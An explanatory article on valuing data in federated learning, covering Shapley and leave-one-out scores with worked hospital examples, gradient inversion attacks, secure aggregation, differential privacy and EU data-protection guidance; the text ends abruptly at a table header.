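# Federated and Privacy-Preserving Data Valuation

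## The problem of valuing data that nobody else may inspect

Federated and privacy-preserving data valuation is the study of how to measure what a dataset adds to an AI model when the dataset's owner does not show it to the model's developer. The owners are typically hospitals, banks and drug companies. Their records would improve many models, but privacy law or commercial interest keeps those records on the owners' machines. The owners can still take part in training by sending the developer changes to a model instead of data, computing jointly with the developer under encryption, or training a separate part of the model on their own machines. Measuring how much each owner has contributed is harder, because people usually judge data by looking at it.

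### The disclosure dilemma

A developer who is thinking of buying a dataset would like to test it first, by training the model with and without it and comparing the results on a test set. But the developer needs the data to run this test, and once the developer has it, the owner has lost control of it and has little left to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general in 1962, and it is now called Arrow's information paradox. A buyer who has inspected a piece of information cannot "unknow" it, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) puts it. If sellers refuse inspection, buyers who cannot tell good information from bad will pay only the average price, and the sellers with the best information will then leave the market.

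*Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) gives the example of a researcher building a detector for phishing emails on a company network. Few other companies will hand over their emails, at least not for free, and she cannot find out what the emails are worth to her without training on them. So she either buys data without knowing whether it will help or makes no progress.

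The sums are larger between institutions, because collaborating costs money even before training starts. *Should We Combine Our Data?* (Haghifam, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists legal agreements, governance approvals and dedicated infrastructure among the upfront costs. It also mentions the fear that a prospective partner will use the data independently and then decline to collaborate. One of its examples shows why a written description of the data helps little. A screening clinic holds only records of patients who needed no referral, and a diagnostic centre holds only records of referred patients. Neither can train a useful classifier alone, since each has records of only one of the two outcomes. Whether they could train one together depends on how the two datasets fit, which neither can tell from its own records.

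Buyers of hospital data rely on substitutes for full inspection. According to *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), they ask for sample extracts before signing, and they pay more for data from higher-tier hospitals because they take the tier as a sign of qualities such as standardised protocols and reliable metadata. But an extract discloses some of the data, and a hospital's tier doesn't show whether its patients resemble those already in the buyer's data. The buyer must also decide how much data to buy. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) points out that the right quantity depends on the seller's costs and on how informative the data are, neither of which the buyer can verify before a contract.

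### A round of federated learning

Federated learning lets contributors help train a model without handing over their data, but the data are still difficult to judge. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced it for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The data stay with the contributors, often called clients, and a central server, usually run by the model's developer, combines the model updates they send back.

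1. The server picks some or all of the contributors and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers, the parameters $w_t$.
2. Each contributor $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ records. It takes a small batch of records, works out which way the parameters should move to reduce the model's error, moves them a small step that way and goes on to the next batch, often for several passes over the data.
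3. It sends the new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server or, which comes to the same thing, the change from $w_t$. This change is the model update.
4. The server averages the results, giving each contributor a weight in proportion to its number of records:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of records among the contributors in the round. If one hospital has 300 records and arrives at 0.8 for some parameter, and another has 100 records and arrives at 0.4, the new value is 0.7. The server then sends out the new model and the next round begins.

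Each round starts with everyone receiving the same model because the average of networks that started from different parameters can perform badly. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did clearly better on the full training set than either network alone.

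The weight $n_k/n$ depends only on the number of records, not their quality. A hospital with 10,000 carelessly labelled scans gets ten times the weight of a hospital with 1,000 careful ones, so the averaging formula cannot also be used to measure the value of each hospital's data.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) separates "cross-device" federated learning, which involves up to ten billion phones or other devices, from "cross-silo" federated learning, which typically involves 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals. A phone will probably take part only once in a given task, the server cannot address it individually, and 5% or more of the phones in a round can be expected to drop out. An organisation is identifiable, almost always reachable and able to take part in many rounds. Scoring individual contributors makes most sense in the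 cross-silo setting, where the server can follow one party throughout training and there is somebody to pay or exclude.

Federations also differ in how the data are split among the parties. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls federated learning horizontal when the parties hold the same kinds of facts about different people, as two regional banks do, and vertical when they hold different facts about the same people. In a vertical federation, for example, a bank may know the incomes and credit ratings of a city's residents, while an online shop knows what the same residents browse and buy. The averaging formula fits only the horizontal case, in which all parties train the same parameters. In the vertical case, each party holds the parameters for its own columns of the data, and the parties must cooperate again for every prediction. When a party leaves, the model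 in a horizontal federation has fewer examples to learn from, while the model in a vertical one loses some of its inputs.

### From utility to the Shapley value

A coalition is any subset $S$ of the $N$ contributors. The utility function $v$ assigns each coalition a number $v(S)$, usually the gain in test-set accuracy of the model that the coalition produces. The empty coalition produces no gain, so $v(\emptyset)=0$. Xu and colleagues instead use the drop in the model's average test loss, a finer-grained measure of error, from adding the new dataset to the old.

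Whatever the measure, the scores depend on the test set. Pejó, Biczók and Ács, in an article for *ERCIM News*, observe that contributors with different kinds of data may disagree about the same update because it scores well on one party's records and badly on another's. One solution is a test set that everybody accepts as representative. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, assume that one exists and suggest that synthetic data could supply it. That is a strong assumption in a federation whose members joined because none of them had representative data.

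The simplest score is leave-one-out, the utility that the full group $I$ loses when contributor $i$ drops out:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) = v(I) - v(I \setminus \{i\})$$

It takes only $N+1$ models to score everybody. Ghorbani and Zou, in *Data Shapley* (2019), rejected it because it fails their conditions for an equitable valuation, and proposed the Shapley value for training data instead. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had devised this rule in the early 1950s for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, and *Secure-CHG* (2026), a proposal for defending federated learning against bad updates, describes it as the "gold standard" of data valuation. The Shapley value of contributor $i$ is

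$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq I \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the gain that $i$ brings to coalition $S$. If the contributors join one at a time in a random order, the fraction in front of the bracket is the probability that $i$ finds exactly the coalition $S$ on arrival. This is because, in $|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!$ of the $N!$ possible orders, the members of $S$ come first, in any order, then $i$, then everyone else. The Shapley value is therefore the average gain that $i$ brings on joining.

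It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(I)$, so the whole gain is shared out.
- Symmetry: two contributors who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a contributor who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if the utility is the sum of two others, say accuracy on two separate tasks, each score is the sum of the scores for the two tasks.

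According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, Shapley's own list had three axioms, because his version of efficiency already implies the null-player rule. Researchers dispute the linearity axiom. In *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020) find it useful because an owner whose data serve several applications can add up the scores from each. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues think it has little practical relevance in federated learning, where updates are sequential and their effects do not simply add. Without linearity, however, the other axioms no longer determine a unique rule.

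### Three hospitals

Suppose that hospitals A, B and C train a diagnostic model together. Each possible coalition of hospitals raises the model's accuracy by the following number of percentage points.

| Coalition | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain $v$ | 6 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

A and B overlap. Each is worth 6 points alone, but together they reach only 8. C is weak alone but combines well with either of them. The next table shows what each hospital adds in each of the six orders of arrival, with the two scores at the bottom.

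| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Shapley value (average) | 4.17 | 4.17 | 3.67 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The Shapley value ranks C last, while leave-one-out ranks it first. A and B can each make up for most of the loss if the other leaves, so leave-one-out gives both a low score. These scores correctly forecast what happens when one hospital leaves, but adding them up is misleading. A and B score 4 points between them, yet accuracy would fall by 9 points if both left. The three leave-one-out scores sum to 8, leaving 4 of the 12 points unassigned, whereas the Shapley values sum to 12.

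Some versions of the formula in circulation have incorrect weights. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, for example, invert a binomial coefficient, which would make the three hospitals' shares add up to 25 points instead of 12.

Suppose the overlap were complete and B's data were an exact copy of A's, so that A and B together reached 6 points and all three hospitals 10. Leave-one-out would then give A and B nothing, a defect that *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) illustrates with a duplicated record. The Shapley value would credit all three hospitals, giving A and B 3.17 each and C 3.67. In a federation of only A and C, however, A would get 6.5, so the copy would roughly halve A's credit. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) calls this result unfair, because a copy adds no new information and its holder gains at the creator's expense. The symmetry axiom nevertheless requires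 identical data to get identical scores, whoever had them first. To treat the original differently, a server would have to identify which dataset was the copy without being able to inspect either one.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. $N$ hospitals form $2^N$ coalitions, so three hospitals need eight evaluations, including the empty coalition, and ten need 1,024. Twenty need more than a million, which would take one machine about 120 years at an hour per model. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) calls the exact computation intractable for federations of more than 20 members. Wang and colleagues add two objections specific to federated learning. The definition requires the utility of every coalition, and to measure it, contributors would have to train and communicate again for each one. The definition also assumes that order does not matter, but in federated learning the steps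 usually shrink as training goes on, so a contributor who joins late may move the model less than one who joined early.

### Who sees, who computes, who could lie

Any scheme for scoring hidden data has to determine who sees what. In basic federated learning, the server reads every update, and updates can leak the data behind them. Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates, differential privacy adds noise that masks any single record, and secure multi-party computation lets the parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. All three make scoring harder because, as Pejó and colleagues put it, privacy protection aims to hide the individual contribution that scoring aims to measure. With secure aggregation, the server in the hospital example could tell that the federation gained 12 points but not how to divide them. The score also reveals information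 about the data. Xu and colleagues either let both sides see the score and accept the leak, or reveal only a single bit, whether to buy, by comparing the score with a threshold that the developer fixes beforehand.

The server is the obvious choice to compute the scores if it can read the updates. Otherwise, the contributors must score themselves or one another. Working federations have mostly avoided this problem. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects. Every deployment relied on a single trusted coordinator and legal contracts, and the members tended to be similar in size, which makes an equal split easier to accept. The interviewees described one real use of contribution scoring, by academic researchers on a system separate from the contributors'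 own network.

The last question is who could lie. Cryptographers distinguish an honest-but-curious party, which follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees, from a malicious one, which may do anything. The same party can behave differently at different stages. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that contributors train honestly, because they all want a good model, and then misreport their scores if they can. Contributors have a clear motive to misreport if a contributor's reward rises with its own score and falls with everyone else's, as Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) assume in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*. If hospital A computes its own leave-one-out score under secure aggregation and reports 5 instead of 2, the server can't check the score because it has no figure for B and C alone.

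## What a model update reveals, and how it is hidden

A hospital that keeps its records on its own machines can still leak them through the model updates it sends out. Whoever runs the server has the model that the hospital started from, and can sometimes use it and the update to reconstruct the records. The two main defences for contributors are secure aggregation and differential privacy.

### Working backwards from an update

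The leak is easiest to see in a single neuron, the basic unit of a neural network. The neuron multiplies each input $x_k$ by a weight $w_k$, then adds up the products and a constant $b$, the bias, to get $z=\sum_k w_k x_k + b$. Training relies on the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the model's error $\ell$ changes as that parameter rises. For one record the gradient is

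$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = c\,x_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = c, \qquad \text{where } c=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}$$

Dividing a weight's gradient by the bias's gradient returns the input exactly, a result that *SSGD* (2020) credits to Phong and colleagues. Suppose a patient's age and blood pressure enter the model as 0.6 and 0.8, and the bias's gradient $c$ is 0.5. The hospital sends 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the server divides the first two numbers by the third to recover 0.6 and 0.8.

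The label, such as a diagnosis, leaks as well. When a classifier trains on one record, the gradient at its final outputs is negative for the correct class and positive for all the others. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) used these signs in *iDLG* to identify the label with certainty.

In a network with many layers, the server can search for the data instead. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, started from a random input $x$ and label $y$, computed the gradient that this invented record would produce, and adjusted the record step by step until its gradient matched the observed gradient $g$:

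$$\min_{x,\,y}\; d\bigl(\nabla \ell(x,y),\, g\bigr)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two gradients. Before Zhu and colleagues' work, many researchers thought gradients were safe to share. Zhu and colleagues recovered pixel-accurate images and text that matched token by token, though in their published code they attacked a small, shallow network. Pruning, which sets the smallest gradient entries to zero, worked best among the defences they tested that left training unchanged.

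### What attackers can recover now

Contributors normally train on batches, so the server receives the sum of each batch's gradients. However, a common type of neuron outputs zero and contributes no gradient when its total $z$ is negative. If only one record in the batch activates such a neuron, the neuron's gradient comes from that record alone, and division recovers the record.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, use one recovered record to recover others. Their attack runs the recovered record through the server's copy of the model, computes its contribution to every other neuron's gradient, and subtracts that contribution. A neuron that two records had activated then holds the gradient of only one, which the server can recover in turn. On ImageNet photographs, a server that only observed the gradients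 recovered 99.7% of a batch of 64 and 94.7% of a batch of 128, but only 17.5% of a batch of 256. They report that the previous best passive method, *SPEAR++* (2025), handles about 65 records on a network of the same width and fails at 150. A malicious server that changed the first layer's biases before sending out the model recovered 98% of a batch of 300.

These figures come from a two-layer network with random weights, and each contributor sent the gradient of one batch. In the standard procedure, a contributor takes many steps over many batches before sending an update. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave that case to future work.

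Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) reach a more reassuring result for modern vision models in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They used a stronger version of the search by Zhu and colleagues and gave the attacker the correct labels. The table's results for the two-layer network are from Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, and the rest are from Valadi and colleagues. The server follows the protocol in every case.

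| Model | Data | Batch size | What the server recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | ImageNet photographs | 128 | 94.7% of the images, exactly |
| Two-layer network | Smartphone motion data, in tabular form | 64 | Every record, exactly |
| Two-layer network | Smartphone motion data, in tabular form | 128 | 47.5% of the records, exactly |
| ResNet-18, pre-activation version | Small CIFAR-10 images | 16 | Images with recognisable content |
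| Swin-T | ImageNet photographs | 1 | Coarse shapes and colours |
| Swin-T | ImageNet photographs | 2 | Almost nothing but noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet photographs | 1 | Traces of colour at most |
| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet, DETR (object detectors) | COCO photographs | 1 | Noise or faint colour |

The two sets of results are compatible because the networks process their inputs differently. The two-layer network feeds raw inputs straight into a fully connected layer, where the division trick works. The modern models mix the pixels through many layers, which hinders the attacker's search. Small design choices also matter. ResNet-18 leaked when normalisation came before each convolution and resisted the attack when it came after.

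This offers hospitals only limited reassurance. Many models for tabular patient records start with a fully connected layer. Valadi and colleagues also warn that common medical-imaging models, which are small and work at low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. They tested only one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have a generative model of the data. According to *GUIDE* (2025), such attackers need a surrogate dataset similar to the victim's, which a developer looking for more hospital scans may well have.

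Researchers have also applied gradient inversion to more targets. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) extends exact reconstruction to convolutional layers, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that accumulate leaks over several rounds or recover text from language models.

Unusual records are at greatest risk because they activate neurons that few others do. In one batch of 256 images, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack recovered 61 before stalling, and most of those were atypical. In hospital data, the unusual records could belong to patients with rare conditions, and may be the reason a developer wants the data.

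An attacker may also use a membership inference attack, which tests whether a known person's record was in the training data without reconstructing it. If all the patients in the dataset have the same disease, a successful attack reveals that the person has it.

### Secure aggregation with three hospitals

Bonawitz and colleagues published SecAgg, the best-known protocol for secure aggregation, in 2017. *LightSecAgg* (2021) illustrates the protocol with three users. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and -1 for some parameter.

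1. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret seed by Diffie-Hellman key exchange (*Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning*, 2024). Each combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same number. The server sees only the public keys and cannot compute it. A random-number generator turns the seed into a mask that both hospitals know. Let the masks be 12 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 9 for B and C.
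2. Each hospital also draws a private mask from a seed of its own: 6 for A, 11 for B and 4 for C.
3. Each hospital splits its private key and its private seed into three shares, one per hospital, so that any two shares reveal the secret and one reveals nothing. In Shamir's method, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Two points fix the line, but one leaves the height open.
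4. Each hospital adds its masks to its update and sends the result. Within a pair, one hospital adds the common mask and the other subtracts it.
5. The server adds up what it receives. The pairwise masks cancel. The hospitals then send their shares of the private seeds, from which the server rebuilds the private masks and subtracts them.

| Hospital | Update | Pairwise masks | Private mask | Sent to the server |
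|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +12 +20 | +6 | 41 |
| B | 5 | -12 +9 | +11 | 13 |
| C | -1 | -20 -9 | +4 | -26 |
| Sum | 7 | 0 | 21 | 28 |

The server receives 41, 13 and -26, learns that the private masks total 21, and obtains the correct sum, 7. It cannot tell whether the updates were 3, 5 and -1 or, say, 0, 0 and 7. Real protocols let the numbers wrap around at a fixed maximum, like hours on a clock, so that even the size of a masked value reveals nothing about the update.

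If C drops out before sending its update, the server holds 41 + 13 = 54, which still contains the masks of 20 and 9 that C's update would have cancelled. A and B therefore send their shares of C's private key. The server uses these to rebuild the two masks, subtracts them and A's and B's private masks, and gets 54 - 29 - 17 = 8, the sum of A's and B's updates.

The private masks protect a hospital whose message arrives late. Suppose the server assumes C has dropped out and rebuilds C's pairwise masks, and then C's message arrives. Without a private mask, the message would be -30, and the server could add back 29 to get C's update of -1. With the private mask, the server gets only 3, which is the update plus an unknown number. This works only if the hospitals release shares of just one secret per hospital. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) describes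 how the server rebuilds the pairwise masks of hospitals that dropped out and the private masks of those that stayed.

### What the sum still gives away

Secure aggregation offers little protection against the other contributors in a small federation. As Jaramillo Velez and colleagues note, every contributor receives the combined model and can subtract its own update from it. Hospital A can therefore learn that B and C together contributed 4. If only A and B take part, or if C drops out, the sum is 8, and A can subtract its 3 to get B's 5 exactly. Two of the three hospitals can also work out the third's update exactly by sharing their own with each other.

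The sum can also leak records. If four hospitals each send the gradient of 16 records, the sum is, apart from a constant factor, the gradient of one batch of 64. The attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovers nearly all of such a batch on the network they tested. The server would not know which hospital a recovered record came from, which Jaramillo Velez and colleagues consider a benefit of secure aggregation. This protects the patient less if the record itself identifies them. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also say that secure aggregation alone fails against membership inference, which is why developers typically combine it with differential privacy.

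Masking model updates to protect honest contributors also hides harmful updates. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can submit arbitrary parameters when the server sees only masked values. Pejó and Jaramillo Velez, writing in *ERCIM News*, mention a contributor that does not know its own data are noisy or biased. The server can no longer find either kind of contributor by comparing updates.

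The computing load matters less for hospitals than for phones because the number of pairwise masks grows with the square of the number of contributors. A federation of 100 organisations has 4,950 pairs, while one of a million phones would have about 500 billion. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022) judges SecAgg too demanding for large-scale use.

### Differential privacy

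Differential privacy limits how much any output, including a sum of updates, can depend on one record. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D')\in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for outputs that break the limit. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, an output that has a 10% chance without a patient's record has at most a 27% chance with it. An attacker therefore learns little from the output about whether the patient took part, whatever else the attacker knows.

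Noise can mask a record only if the record's influence has an upper limit, the sensitivity. Gradients have no natural limit, so the contributor imposes one by clipping. It computes the gradient $g$ of each record separately and shrinks any that is longer than a chosen length $C$:

$$g \;\leftarrow\; g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

With $C=1$, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing one record changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most $C$, and the contributor adds random noise proportional to $C/\varepsilon$. A low $C$ requires less noise but discards more of what the model could have learned from records with large gradients. Clipping a contributor's whole update, rather than each record's gradient, protects the entire dataset as a unit, which suits a phone with one user better than a hospital with thousands of patients.

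The total noise depends on who adds it. Suppose that one record can change a hospital's update by at most 1, and that $\varepsilon=1$. Laplace noise, a standard choice for protecting a single number, then has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the three hospitals do not trust the server and each adds this noise before sending its update, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 2.4, against a true sum of 7. If a trusted party adds noise once, to the sum, a standard deviation of about 1.4 is enough, because a record changes the sum by no more than it changes its own hospital's update. With 100 contributors, the standard deviations would be about 14 and 1.4.

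Secure aggregation allows a compromise. Because the server sees only the sum, each contributor can add a fraction of the noise, and the fractions add up to the full amount. Contributors then don't have to trust the server with the exact sum, but they do have to trust one another. Colluding contributors can subtract their own fractions of the noise, and if contributors drop out, their fractions are missing from the sum.

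How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on the amount of data. The sum of the gradients tends to grow with the number of records a hospital has, but the required noise stays the same size, so small hospitals lose the most. Every training round also releases another output, so more rounds require more noise to keep the same overall guarantee. By the simplest accounting, ten rounds at $\varepsilon=1$ give only the guarantee of $\varepsilon=10$. In their review of earlier work on scoring, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues write that adding noise to the contributors' updates before evaluating them severely degraded utility in one scheme, though they give no figure.

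### Whether updates are personal data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, so a federation could freely exchange updates that were truly anonymous. Valadi and colleagues describe two Swedish healthcare providers that used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, and the project did not go beyond the pilot. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that the parties assess the risks.

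In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (EDPB, 2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all means reasonably likely to be used. Authorities decide this case by case.

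In a joint report, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, applied similar reasoning to federated learning. AEPD and EDPS (2025) warn against assuming that either the updates or the resulting model are anonymous, but add that reconstructing the training data from updates will usually not be straightforward and may be impossible. They say the controller, the party legally responsible for the data, should assess the risk before the system starts and add safeguards such as secure aggregation or differential privacy where needed. The report is not an EDPS policy position.

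In July 2026 the EDPB adopted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (EDPB, 2026), a draft that was open for consultation until 30 October (Inside Privacy, 2026). Under the guidelines, which take account of a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (IDPC, 2026), the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. A research institute that receives hospital extracts and decides how to use them may judge identifiability by its own means of identifying people, while a company that processes data on the hospital's behalf must judge it by the hospital's means. By this logic, an independent developer that sees only a sum has a stronger claim that its data is anonymous than a contractor that runs the server for the hospitals.

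Summing updates does not by itself make them anonymous, because the EDPB holds that aggregate data can still relate to an individual if some technique can extract information about that person. A contractual promise not to invert the updates does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures, which is a difficulty for the contract-based federations that Kuo and colleagues studied. The guidelines also treat a dataset as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. An update would fail that test if an attacker could identify even a few unusual patients from it.

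## Scoring contributors when the server can read each update

If the server receives every update unmasked, it can score contributors without asking them for extra work. It averages the updates from any group of contributors, which gives the model that group would have produced in that round, and tests that model. This exposes contributors to the leaks described above, but it provides the standard for judging scores computed from masked or noisy updates.

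### A Shapley value for every round

Wang and colleagues built the federated Shapley value on this idea in 2020. Suppose that in round $t$ the server starts from the model $w_t$ and selects a set $I_t$ of contributors, each of which returns an update $\Delta_k$. For any coalition $S$ of them, the server computes

$$w_t(S) = w_t + \sum_{k\in S}\frac{n_k}{n_S}\,\Delta_k$$

where $n_S$ is the number of records the coalition holds. The coalition's utility $u_t(S)$ is the test accuracy of this model minus that of $w_t$. The server then applies the ordinary Shapley formula to the round, with $I_t$ as the full group and $u_t$ as the utility. A contributor that the server did not select scores zero for the round. The final score is the sum over all rounds. Nobody trains anything twice.

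The result differs from the Shapley value that retraining would give. Every coalition in round $t$ starts from $w_t$, which hospital A may already have influenced, so the score doesn't measure the difference between the federation and one that A never joined. The two values are equal if training lasts one round and everyone takes part.

Scoring each round separately and adding up the scores preserves linearity and efficiency. Efficiency holds because each round's scores add up to that round's gain in accuracy, and those gains add up to the final model's total gain. The null-player rule and symmetry hold within a round, but symmetry fails between contributors whom the server picks in different rounds. Suppose A and B hold identical records, but A takes part in round 1, when accuracy rises by 20 points, and B takes part in round 30, when it rises by 0.2. If each receives the same share of its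 round's gain, A scores 100 times as much as B.

When the server picks contributors at random in each round, two contributors with identical data have the same expected score. But a federation trains its model only once, and in a single run their scores can differ widely. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, gave two of ten contributors the same handwritten digits and had the server pick three contributors in each of ten rounds. In 65% of 50 runs, the lower of the two contributors' scores was less than half the higher.

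To fix this, Fan and colleagues estimate what the absent contributors would have added. They arrange the utilities in a table with a row for each round and a column for each possible coalition. In each row, the server can fill in only the coalitions made up of contributors it picked that round. But successive rows are similar, as are the columns of coalitions with similar data, so the server can estimate the gaps the way recommender systems predict missing ratings. If the estimates are perfect, identical data receive identical scores. The server must have selected everybody together in at least one round. The proof that the table is regular enough to estimate the gaps also assumes models simpler than neural networks. For neural networks, Fan and colleagues relied on experiments.

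A federation of hospitals can avoid random selection by including every member in each round, but gains still shrink as training goes on, so a hospital that joins late scores less. Wang and colleagues tried scaling each round's scores to the same overall size. This made contributors with wrong labels easier to spot, but the scores no longer satisfied efficiency or linearity.

In other tests, the federated Shapley value was better than leave-one-out at finding contributors with wrong labels when each contributor held only a few kinds of digit, and about equally good when each held a mix. When the lowest-scoring contributors were removed before retraining, leave-one-out scores sometimes worked better, and both scores were less useful on the CIFAR-10 photographs than on digits.

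### Testing fewer models

Scoring ten contributors over 100 rounds requires 102,400 tests, which would take about 28 hours at one second each. In *GTG-Shapley*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that testing took about 98.5% of the scoring time in a federation of ten contributors.

The usual shortcut is to draw some orders of arrival at random and average the gains over them. This is less useful in small federations. By the bound that Wang and colleagues use, a round with ten contributors needs about 4,800 random orders for a 95% chance that every score's error is at most 5% of the utility's range, while the exact calculation takes only 1,024 tests. Sampling saves work in larger rounds, or if the server stops as soon as the scores settle and gives up that guarantee.

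GTG-Shapley also skips tests that would barely change the scores. It skips a round if the model barely improved. Within a round, it adds contributors in each order until the coalition's accuracy is close to the full group's, then gives the remaining contributors zero for that order. In the three-hospital example, the order A, C, B reaches 10 of the 12 points after two hospitals. If the server stops once the gap is within 3 points, B gets 0 for that order instead of 2. Contributors added early get most of the gain, so the server also rotates contributors through the first positions.

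Liu and colleagues tested GTG-Shapley with ten contributors on handwritten digits, comparing its scores with Shapley values computed by full retraining. When all contributors had the same amount and mix of data, GTG-Shapley ran 7.4 times faster than the fastest earlier method and was slightly more accurate. Its errors were largest when the contributors held different digits, which is closer to the case of hospitals with different patients.

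Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Shapley*, avoid testing coalitions altogether. They score each training record in two parts. The "drop" is the immediate effect of a training step on that record, measured by the change in error on validation data (another name for test data used during training). The "ripple" is the effect on later rounds. If a record has shifted the model's parameters by a small amount $\delta_t$, then one round later the shift is roughly

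$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I-\eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the step size and $H_t$ describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. With a single parameter, $\eta=0.1$ and $H=2$, each round shrinks the shift by a fifth, and 11% of it remains after ten rounds. In a direction where the error hardly curves, the shift persists.

The full matrix is too large to compute for a neural network, so Zeng and colleagues keep only the directions of strongest curvature, 20 per round in their runtime tests. Their approximation therefore assigns no ripple to a shift outside those directions, although by the formula above such a shift would last longest.

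Ripple Shapley took 985 seconds for 100 rounds, averaged over CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), about twice as long as training without scoring. It was 62 times faster than AFedSV+, an adaptive Shapley method that took 61,438 seconds, and 4.6 times faster than S-FedAvg, the fastest Shapley-based competitor, which took 4,532 seconds. The federated Shapley value took 48,283 seconds.

Zeng and colleagues tested their scores by using them to weight contributors during training and measuring how well the model coped with corrupted data. They did not compare the scores with exact Shapley values, which they consider a poor guide to practical usefulness. The model matched or beat the alternatives in nearly all tests, which supports using the scores in training but is weaker evidence that they would divide a payment fairly. Contributors also calculate the drops themselves, so the server has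 to trust them. By design, contributors who join early score higher than later ones with identical data, which Zeng and colleagues compare to the advantage of entering a market first.

*Rewarding the Heroes* keeps the coalitions but forms them from groups of contributors:

1. The server compresses each update to 1,024 numbers (2,048 for text models) with a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between updates.
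2. It sorts the $N$ contributors into about $\sqrt{N}$ groups with similar updates.
3. It estimates a Shapley value for each group from 50 random orders, using the fall in validation error as the utility.
4. It divides each group's value among the members according to how strongly their updates point in the direction that reduces the validation error. Members whose updates point the other way get nothing.

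One experiment used 224,316 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, split among 100 simulated hospitals. Sampling 50 orders of ten groups takes 500 tests per round. The reference method sampled 10,000 orders of all 100 hospitals, which could take up to a million tests. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means a method ranks the contributors exactly as the reference does, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

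| Method | CIFAR-10, 16 contributors: rank correlation | Time | CheXpert, 100 contributors: rank correlation | Time |
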